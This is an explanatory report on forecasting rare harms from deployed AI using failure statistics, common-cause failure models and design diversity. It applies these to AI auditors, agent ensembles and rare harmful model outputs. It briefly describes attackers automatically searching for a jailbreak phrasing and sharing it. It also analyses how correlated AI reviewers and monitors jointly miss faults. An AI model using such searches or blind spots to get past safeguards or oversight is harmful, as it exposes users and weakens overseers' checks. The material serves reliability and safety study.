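# Forecasting Rare Harms from Deployed AI: Base Rates and Coincident Failures of Shared Components

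## What a failure rate is and when past counts predict future harm

Forecasting rare harms from deployed AI means estimating how often systems already in public use will cause a given kind of damage, and how much damage they will cause each time. Epidemiologists, insurers and aviation engineers have long made such forecasts by counting accidents, dividing by the amount of use and projecting the rate forward. How well this works for AI depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

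A chatbot (a program that uses a large language model to answer typed questions) occasionally gives someone bad medical advice. Most conversations go fine, and each case of bad advice involves its own user and question. As with road accidents in a large country, nobody can name the next victim, but the yearly total changes little. The company behind the chatbot could also release a faulty update that garbles drug doses for every user on the same day. This would be a coincident failure, meaning that many systems fail at or near the same time, and it could happen after years without such a failure.

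### Rates, exposure and severity

A base rate is how often an event has occurred per unit of exposure in a defined class of past cases. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts the events, such as conversations, miles or flight hours. Severity is the size of the harm from one event, in money, injuries or whatever unit suits. Together they give

expected harm = exposure × event rate × mean severity.

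Suppose a service's operator expects a billion conversations next year, bad advice occurs once per million conversations, and the average case costs $200 to fix. The expected harm is then 1,000 cases, at a total cost of $200,000.

The formula gives an average, and two harms with the same average can follow very different patterns over time. Suppose the provider ships 50 updates a year, one update in a thousand is badly faulty, and a faulty one harms 20,000 people. On average, that is 0.05 faulty updates and 1,000 people harmed a year, the same number of people as for bad advice. But the bad-advice total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in most years, while the update total will be zero in 95 years out of 100 and 20,000 or more in the rest. Five years of records would contain about 5,000 cases of bad advice and, with a probability of 78%, no faulty updates.

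How often a failure happens depends on the number of uses as well as the rate per use. A failure in one conversation in a million happens about twenty times a week if there are a billion conversations a year, which is enough to count. A failure in one update in a thousand has a far higher rate per trial, but with weekly updates it happens only about once in twenty years.

The contrast depends on whether failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Failures in two users' conversations may be nearly independent, but not when the fault is in a shared component, which is a model, dataset, software package, supplier or network that several systems depend on.

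### What a count can tell, including a count of zero

When events occur one at a time and at random, at a constant low rate, their number in a fixed amount of exposure follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly y events is e^(−μ) μ^y / y!. Coin tossing leads to the same formula when the number of tosses n is very large, the chance of heads p is very small and np equals μ. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √μ. With a thousand expected events, the standard deviation is about 32, or 3% of the mean; with ten, it is about 3, or 32%. Hanley (2015) points out in the course notes *Intensity Rates* that, because the mean determines the variance, a statistician can put an interval around a single observed count without outside information about the spread.

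The 95% interval around six events runs from 2.20, the lowest mean at which six or more events would occur at least 2.5% of the time, to 13.06, the highest mean at which six or fewer would. For a count of y events, the limits can be calculated directly as half the 2.5th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2y degrees of freedom and half the 97.5th percentile with 2(y + 1). The limits below come from Hanley's table, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, and are applied here to a log of one million conversations.

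| Events in 1 million conversations | 95% interval for the expected number per million | Same interval per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.00 (one-sided) | 0 to 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 30 to 5,570 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 4,800 to 18,390 |
| 30 | 20.24 to 42.83 | 20,240 to 42,830 |

Ten events are enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two either way. With one or two events, the interval is so wide that the central estimate means little. Hanley reprints a 1989 newspaper story with the headline claim that leukaemia rates had tripled near an Ontario nuclear plant. The ratio of 3.5 came from two cases against an expected 0.57, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.6. The story left a second plant to its last paragraph, although that plant had 18 cases against an expected 12.8, which gave a ratio of 1.4 and a much narrower interval of 0.8 to 2.2.

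A rate is the count divided by the exposure, and dividing the count's upper and lower limits by the same exposure gives the limits for the rate. In Quebec in 1971, 33 women aged 55 to 60 died of lung cancer over 131,200 woman-years of exposure, a rate of 25 per 100,000 woman-years with an interval from 17.3 to 35.3.

The zero row of the table has its own name, the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no event, an upper 95% bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. The derivation takes two lines. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n; set it equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, and n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval would put the upper limit at 3.69/n, and a one-sided 99% bound is 4.61/n.)

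If one million conversations contain no bad advice, the bound is three per million, so that result is compatible with about 3,000 cases in the next billion. That figure is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the true rate could be zero. But if the rate were one per million, a test of a million conversations would still find no cases 37% of the time, and about 1,000 of the next billion conversations would contain the bad advice. Lowering the bound to one per billion requires three billion conversations with no bad advice.

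Doctors have often needed reminding that a risk is not zero just because no adverse event has been observed. *Probability of Adverse Events That Have Not Yet Occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) made this point to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of keyhole operations.

### When a count carries over to the future

This arithmetic rests on conditions that a deployed AI system can easily break. The first is that someone can recognise an event. A crash is fairly obvious, but two doctors may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was bad advice, and the user may never find out. When a medical study records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. Less thorough monitoring raises the upper bound on the failure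 rate. If a monitor catches only one harmful conversation in ten, zero alarms in a million conversations are consistent with up to 30 harmful ones per million, or 30,000 in the next billion.

In other cases, exposure can be the unknown. People can count the wrong-number calls they receive, but not the calls that strangers dialled correctly. Voluntary reports of drug side effects also leave exposure unknown, and nobody knows what share of cases people report. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance in which regulators advise against using such reports to assign frequencies and favour the rule of three. As a result, some side effects that never appeared in trials look more common than they are.

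A failure count also describes only a particular system in a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, call reliability prediction a sophisticated form of extrapolation, which succeeds only if the tests statistically match the inputs that the program will meet in operation. They note that even the same operating system has very different reliability at different sites, and they knew of no method for turning a record from one environment into a forecast for another. A chatbot whose early users were programmers may have no recorded failures on questions that its later users, such as worried parents, rarely ask. Repairs also make past counts less useful, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it makes the system, and confidence returns only after a long run without failures.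 A provider that changes its model every few weeks restarts at least part of the count each time.

An estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Replaying a thousand prompts a thousand times each produces a million conversations but tests only a thousand prompts. Hanley suggests that the yearly number of plane crashes may be closer to a Poisson distribution than the yearly number of deaths in them, because one crash kills many people at once. For the faulty update, each update is a trial. Five clean years at 50 updates a year make 250 trials, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% per update, or 0.6 faulty updates a year, twelve times the rate assumed in the example above. The billions of conversations in those five years do not lower that bound. Something similar may have happened with the Bell telephone switches in the United States. Littlewood and Strigini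 mention in passing that the switches, including their complex software, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year before the large outage of 15 January 1990.

A forecast can get the number of events right and still badly misjudge the harm, because incidents differ in severity. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 incidents cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $10 million. The true mean is about $10,100. A company that has seen 200 incidents has an 82% chance of having seen none of the expensive kind, in which case it will estimate the mean at $100. For some distributions, even collecting more data doesn't produce a stable estimate. If the chance of a loss greater than s shrinks only in proportion to 1/s, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the running average keeps jumping upward as larger losses arrive.

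Past failure counts are least reliable as predictors when people are trying to make the system fail. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary users will stumble on such a phrasing about once per million conversations. An attacker who generates variants automatically needs about a million attempts to find one, and can then reuse it and post it for others. For the people who copy it, the failure probability is close to one. When the provider blocks the phrasing, the rate drops and attackers start searching again, so the rate depends on who is searching and how hard. Software is vulnerable to this kind of search because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a bridge fails under excessive load.

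### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Some safety requirements set failure rates far below one in a million. The most familiar one, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft is about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

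Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester could learn from a program that never fails on test. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate, and a tester whose prior belief about it takes the form of a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which work roughly like a failures in b hours of earlier experience. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the program survives a further t hours is

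R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a.

For a tester who starts out ignorant and has seen no failures in t₀ hours, the probability of no failures in the next t hours reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or some 114,000 years on one machine. Similarly, a million conversations without failure give even odds of a second million and roughly one chance in a thousand of a billion more. A stronger prior improves the odds, but the added confidence then comes from the prior rather than the testing. In one of their examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must essentially believe before testing that the median is a million hours.

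Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA with classical statistics. If each input makes the program fail with a constant probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight then implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for one failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. One failure is too few to tell a good system from a bad one with any confidence, and the expected wait for three failures is 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

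This argument largely doesn't apply to failures set off by single inputs, because an AI company may run far more than 10,000 copies of a model at once. That is why bad advice that occurs one time in a million can be measured at all. The argument still applies to faults that a particular date or a change at a supplier triggers in every copy together, because 10,000 copies that run for a year go through only one year's worth of such dates and changes.

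Finding and fixing faults during the test has diminishing returns. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that often cause errors early, leaving many that each cause errors very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to the airliner requirement, assuming that the early trend would continue. They estimated that finding just the last bug necessary to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

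One possible exception is a system that receives inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly. At one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An AI system that makes one consequential decision a day might qualify, but only if someone can also judge each answer in a tenth of a second, which seems doubtful.

The standard reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance injected before a scan, that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Suppose a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is less than five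 times as risky. A beta distribution equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 earlier patients expresses that belief. After the 167 patients without a serious reaction, the 95% upper bound falls to 0.11%, and the probability that the next patient has a reaction falls to 0.022%.

They also warn against using a cautious upper bound in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate, and with that figure the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the mean of a considered prior, updated on the 13,000 negatives, it was 5.3%, so the cautious bound had made the illness look less likely. Expected harm should likewise be calculated from the mean of the event rate. After a million conversations without an event, a prior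 that treats every rate as equally likely gives a mean rate of about one per million, or 1,000 cases per billion, compared with 3,000 from the upper bound. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, gives 500. When no events have been observed, the choice between two priors meant to express ignorance can therefore double the estimate.

The contrast agent has an obvious predecessor, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between programs, so it is unclear whether success with one flight system should count towards a different one. Even a perfect record is limited evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases in a row, that observer should still see a one-in-twelve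 chance that the eleventh is bad. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining test results with a good development record justifies more confidence than either alone, but in Littlewood and Strigini's judgement still far too little to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

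Certifiers have mostly accepted the gap. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approved the Airbus A320, but Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics as conceding that there were matters about the aircraft's software it was "not able to establish to a fully verifiable level". The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

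Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the argument with some amendments. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what one can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program contains no relevant fault at all. Good design and proof are evidence for this claim, which is different from claiming that a program's faults rarely show up. The argument is strong for a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code. It is hard to see how it could apply to a large language model, which everyone expects to make some mistakes, except perhaps to small,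 separate safeguards around the model.

The other option is to design the system so that it needs less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI provider can similarly limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing it to 1% of users and waiting before sending it to the rest. This doesn't show that faulty updates are any rarer, but a fault that would have harmed 20,000 people harms only 200 if it is found during the wait.

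## How a shared component changes the arithmetic

A faulty update counts as one trial however many people use the system, because they all depend on the same component. Similarly, if fifty firms build products on one language model, a fault in that model can reach the customers of all fifty, even though each firm records its own product's failures separately. How useful those records are for forecasting depends on what the products share and how a failure reaches them.

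### Three ways to fail together

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event makes several systems fail directly. Suppose twenty pharmacy apps use the same language model to read prescriptions, and the model's provider releases an update that makes the model drop decimal points. All twenty apps start giving wrong doses on the same day, even though they have no contact with one another.

In a cascade, one system's failure or behaviour causes the next failure. This is a particular risk with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps and often pass results to each other. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, study a chain in which one agent finds a chemical's official web page, a second captures images of the page and a third reads off the hazard warnings. If the first agent opened the page for the wrong chemical, the third would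 report the wrong hazards even if it read perfectly. Adding more agents to read the warnings wouldn't help, because they would all receive the same wrong page.

A cascade spreads further when the systems affect one another more strongly. If each failure causes r further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − r) failures, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the failures may continue until no systems within reach are left.

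In a shared-demand failure, one event makes many systems draw on the same limited reserve at once. Suppose 1,000 customer-service chatbots pass their hardest conversations to one call centre with 25 staff. In any given hour, each chatbot has a 1% chance of needing a human, who then spends an hour on the case. The centre gets an average of ten calls an hour, and if the chatbots need help independently, it gets more than 25 in an hour less than once every six years. But if a snowstorm grounds flights across a continent and raises each chatbot's chance of needing a human to 10%, about 100 calls arrive in an hour for 25 staff, even though no chatbot is faulty and every request for help is justified.

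### A fleet with the same average and a different spread

The theory is most developed for common-cause failures, and the simplest case is a fleet of identical units. If 1,000 units each have a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is also about 1, and more than five units fail on only about one day in 1,700.

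Now suppose that units never fail on their own, but all 1,000 depend on a component that fails one day in 1,000 and stops the whole fleet. Each unit still has a 0.001 chance of failing per day, and the fleet still averages one failure per day. But the standard deviation of the daily count is now about 32, and the probability of no failures in 500 days is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In the independent fleet, even ten days without a failure would have a probability of about one in 22,000. Nobody could tell from a single unit's log which fleet it belonged to, because units in both fail about once per thousand days.

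Most real fleets probably lie between these extremes and can be harder to judge than either. If only a tenth of each unit's risk comes from the shared component, each unit has a 0.0009 chance per day of failing by itself, and the shared component fails one day in 10,000. Three years of operation yield about 1,000 ordinary failures, enough to estimate the ordinary rate to within about 6%. But there is a 90% chance that the shared component doesn't fail in those three years, in which case the daily counts will look just like those of a fleet without one.

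The shared failure comes after 27 years on average, and it causes as many unit failures in one day as the fleet would normally have in three years. It accounts for a tenth of the average harm and about 99% of the variance in the daily count. This is why insurers pay attention to accumulation, the build-up of losses across many insured parties from a single event.

The average is also less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, 1,095 days without a shared failure give an upper bound of 0.27% per day on its probability, 27 times the true figure. If the probability were that high, shared failures would stop an average of 2.7 units a day, three times as many as ordinary failures. So even with over a million unit-days of data and a thousand recorded failures, the operator could underestimate the expected harm by a factor of four. Expanding the fleet to 100,000 units would make the estimate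 of the ordinary failure rate ten times more precise, but it would not change the bound on the shared failure rate.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers often deal with much smaller groups, such as a pair of pumps in a plant that needs only one. Fleming proposed a simple model for nuclear safety systems in 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later included it in its guidance. The model has one extra parameter, the beta factor β, which is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from causes it shares with other units.

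Let p be the probability that a unit fails. Shared causes make it fail with probability βp, and it fails by itself with probability (1 − β)p. Two units both fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail by itself:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than one in a million. The total is about 100 times the one in a million we would get if the failures were independent. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β at the same p.

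| β | Both of two units fail, per million | Multiple of the independent figure | All of three units fail, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |

IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of different designs, as Ghanem and Al-Bander report in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Even at 0.005, the two units fail together six times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

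A third unit greatly reduces the risk when β is zero but adds little otherwise, because the shared cause disables it too. Making each unit more reliable also helps less than it would if failures were independent. If p falls tenfold and β stays the same, the chance that both units fail falls only about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The shared term is larger than the independent one whenever β is greater than about p, so the more reliable the units are, the less sharing it takes for shared failures to make up most of the risk.

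The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, whereas a real fault might disable only those with a certain setting. It also treats all other failures as independent, so two units with nothing in common would have a β of zero.

### Separately built systems and hard inputs

Two systems with no shared component can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for both. For example, two teams of programmers working separately may both forget about leap years. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived a formula for this effect for NASA, which was considering whether several versions of a flight program could back each other up.

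Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that get x wrong. Pick two of the programs at random, independently of each other. On any particular input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in service gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

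where the last step is just the definition of variance. E[θ] is the failure probability of an average program, so (E[θ])² is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the pair does worse than independence predicts, and the more the difficulty varies, the worse it does.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Both coins are tossed under the same condition, which is equally likely to give each a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of landing tails. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins, although neither coin affects the other.

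The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Such a program fails on 0.58% of demands overall, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034%. Instead, both fail on 0.37%, more than 100 times as often. Once one program has failed, the chance that the second fails on the same input is 64%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is hard.

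The same formula applies to the fleet, with days in place of inputs. When all the risk is shared, difficulty is 1 on one day in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.001 and the variance is 0.000999, so the chance that two given units fail on the same day is 0.001, the same as the chance that one given unit fails.

Eckhardt and Lee also studied systems that take the majority vote of several programs. They had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of programs to fail. With an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, using five versions reduced the system's failure probability about a hundredfold. If failures were independent, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen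 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

Voting can even make a system less reliable, because on an input that more than half of all programs get wrong, each extra voter makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of their hypothetical cases, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added. They thought such inputs might be unlikely in practice, but a common misconception in the training data could plausibly create some for language models.

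Duplication can still help. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three programs using a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

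### Deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when the two teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the result becomes

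P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than two independent systems would.

For instance, suppose that half the questions put to a medical chatbot are about children's doses and half are about drug interactions. Chatbots built one way get 2% of the dose questions wrong and none of the interaction questions, while those built another way get 2% of the interaction questions wrong and none of the dose questions. Each chatbot fails on 1% of questions overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one question in 10,000. They never fail on the same question, so the covariance is −0.0001, which exactly cancels the product of the two averages.

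In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends the argument to hardware, where the operating environment takes the place of the input. Two identical pumps may both be more likely to fail on hot days, but if the second had a different design, it might be sensitive to cold instead.

It is unclear how often anyone can achieve a negative covariance on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application, and the one negative example they cite comes from a rather contrived experiment. But diversity can help even when the covariance is positive. Because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, the probability that both members of a mixed pair fail is no higher than the average of that probability for a pair built with method A and a pair built with method B.

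Even with that guarantee, two A systems may be more reliable than one of each if B is a much worse method than A. The guarantee also applies only when one working system is enough. Littlewood and colleagues note that when three systems decide by majority vote, one can construct cases in which using different methods makes the group less reliable, even though the methods are equally good individually.

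### What a thousand correlated observations are worth

The same dependence affects anyone trying to estimate a failure rate. Suppose that m observations each have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, whereas n independent observations would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

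n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 observations give about as much information as 20 independent ones. A million give about the same, because the effective number of observations approaches 1/ρ as m grows. In the fleet where a tenth of the risk is shared, the correlation between two units on the same day is about 0.1, so observing all 1,000 units for a day gives about as much information as observing ten independent units. Observing for more days still helps, as long as the days are independent of one another.

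Repeated tests of language models often have this problem. Tunctürk and colleagues asked three models to read the hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each, and got 267 usable answers. They put the effective sample size between 9 and 267, depending on how closely the repeated answers to the same question agree. When they treated each chemical as one observation instead of ten, they could no longer distinguish the performance of the best single model from that of a majority vote of all three.

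Copies of one model are a particularly cheap source of observations, and Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks how much they add. Suppose that several copies read the same document and estimate some quantity from it. The document is itself off by an error with variance s², and each copy makes a reading error with variance r². If the reading errors have correlation ρ, the average of m estimates has an error variance of

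s² + r²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.

As m grows, this falls towards s² + ρr², because adding copies reduces neither the document's own error nor the part of the reading error that all the copies share.

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, using invented documents with known answers. The reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72, so any number of copies was worth at most about 1.4 independent readings. Ranges computed as if the reports were independent contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. With a fixed number of reports, spreading them over 16 separate sources removed the problem.

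Readers generally cannot tell from the content of the reports whether they are independent, since two honest analysts with separate evidence may write nearly the same thing. Bara tried to count the sources behind reports by grouping similar ones. The number of groups shifted by 1.4 on average when the presentation of the evidence changed, but by only 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero, when the true number of sources changed fourfold.

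Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly notes that forcing agents to reach a consensus can make them agree on a wrong answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software vulnerabilities in which more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that a single test showed did not exist.

### Why the shared part is hard to measure

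The formulas need β, ρ or the variance of difficulty, and the obvious way to estimate any of them is to count joint failures. In the fleet of 1,000 units, where the true β is 0.1, no three-year record gives an estimate close to that value. In 90% of cases the record contains no shared failure, so the natural estimate is zero. In the other 10% it contains at least one day when every unit failed. Such days account for about half or more of all recorded unit failures, which puts the estimate at about 0.5 or higher.

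An upper bound doesn't help much either. After three years without a shared failure, the 95% upper bound on β is about 0.75. Ten shared failures would be enough to estimate their rate to within a factor of about two, but this fleet would take roughly 270 years to have that many.

Engineers therefore often set β from a checklist of how the units differ and how well the designers have separated them. This is sensible, but it makes β a judgement about the design rather than an estimate from the system's own record.

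The variance of difficulty is no easier to estimate. Measuring the difficulty of a single input requires running many independently written programs on it and finding the proportion that fail. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers of a new system can't expect to have this data and must measure the reliability of their particular pair of programs. Even fewer independent language models are available, because few companies train the leading models and their training data overlap.

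Correlation between everyday errors is easier to measure because those errors are common. But a ρ estimated from two models' wrong answers doesn't measure how often a power failure will stop both, since models that make quite different mistakes can still run in the same data centre.

### Applying the models to AI reviewers and agents

Several papers from 2026 apply this theory to AI. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) use the Eckhardt-Lee and Littlewood-Miller models to study programs written by 14 language models. They find that pairing the programs can improve reliability, but that correlated failures remain a problem. The papers on reviewers and agents rely more on assumed values.

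Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a company that uses one AI system to audit another, and assume that each misses 10% of faults. If the two systems' misses were independent, the auditor would catch 90% of the faults that the first system missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the beta-factor model for auditors that have more or less in common with the system they check.

| What the auditor shares with the audited system | Assumed β | Chance of catching a missed fault |
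|---|---|---|
| Same model, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| Different version of the model; some shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| Different vendor, model family and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| Several vendors' models plus a fixed, rule-based check | 0.05 | 85.9% |

Under these assumptions, adding more auditors built on the same model helps very little. Even an unlimited number of them would let through 9.0% of all faults, compared with 1.0% for the original system together with one independent auditor.

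These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose 0.90 and 0.70 themselves, took 0.05 from the top of the IEC 61508 range, and derived 0.46 from a separate finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. They accept that the last row might be no better than the one above it if the rule-based check does not cover a particular kind of fault. They also assume that an internal audit team reports only 60% of what its AI auditor finds, which lowers the 9.9% to 5.9%. Varying that share and the highest β within ranges they considered plausible gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

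Estimating β from a measured correlation also relies on the beta-factor model's assumption that some faults get past every reviewer. Each fault may instead have its own probability of getting past a reviewer, with these probabilities spread continuously between zero and one. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that both models can fit the same data on single reviewers and pairs yet give very different results for larger groups.

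| Number of reviewers | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Under the first model, using more than about three reviewers is pointless, while under the second, nine reviewers are five times as good as two. Determining which model is right requires data on how often three or more reviewers fail together, because testing reviewers in pairs cannot settle the question, however many pairs are tested.

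Tunctürk and colleagues had real test results for their three models, but they also had to assume what fraction of failures was shared. In their version of the beta factor, this is the fraction of the best model's failures that come from a shared cause, which makes all three models fail at once. They tried fractions from zero to one. The estimated failure probability of the majority vote was 3.6% to 6.2% at zero and 3.6% to 7.2% at one, so the assumption seemed to matter little.

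That may be partly because their formula leaves out faults that affect only the two weaker models. The best model did not fail in 90 attempts, which leaves very few failures for a shared cause to explain. The weaker two failed in about 10% and 43% of their runs on chemicals with several warnings. Two wrong votes can be enough to make the outcome wrong, so a fault that affected only those two models would matter a great deal.

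The test results could not rule out such a fault. If the two weaker models failed independently, about three of the runs should have contained errors from both, and none did. But this is very weak evidence that the models fail on different inputs, because all of one model's errors came from one of the seven chemicals and all of the other's came from three. Two such sets chosen at random would have no chemical in common with probability 4/7.

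The software that combines the models' answers by vote is also a shared component. If it fails on 5% of requests, the system fails on at least 5%, however many models take part, and loses most of its advantage over the middle model. In the experiment, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 answers that a single model got wrong. It failed to correct the other one because a server error had removed one of the three models. The voting rule then required the remaining two to agree, and one of them had left out a warning.

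## Laboratory forecasts of rare model behaviour

A language model that answers everyone's queries (messages sent to the model) is a shared component, but its developer can still count each query as a trial. However, a test contains far fewer queries than the model receives in public use. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful reply, the rule of three allows for up to 300 harmful replies in the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer can often narrow this range by measuring how close each test query came to producing a harmful reply.

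### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour, in this case one in 10,000. This probability resembles the difficulty of an input in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, except that it describes many replies from one model instead of many separately written programs.

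A few queries usually account for much of the risk, so the forecast focuses on the highest elicitation probabilities. The "one-in-n level" is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest probabilities run roughly from the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. The aim is to extrapolate from these to the one-in-100,000 level, which probably no query in the test reaches.

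Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher risk. The score can take any value, however large or small, while p stays between zero and one, so extending a line of scores can never produce a probability above 100%.

The line itself comes from extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the fraction of values above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then near the top

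log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

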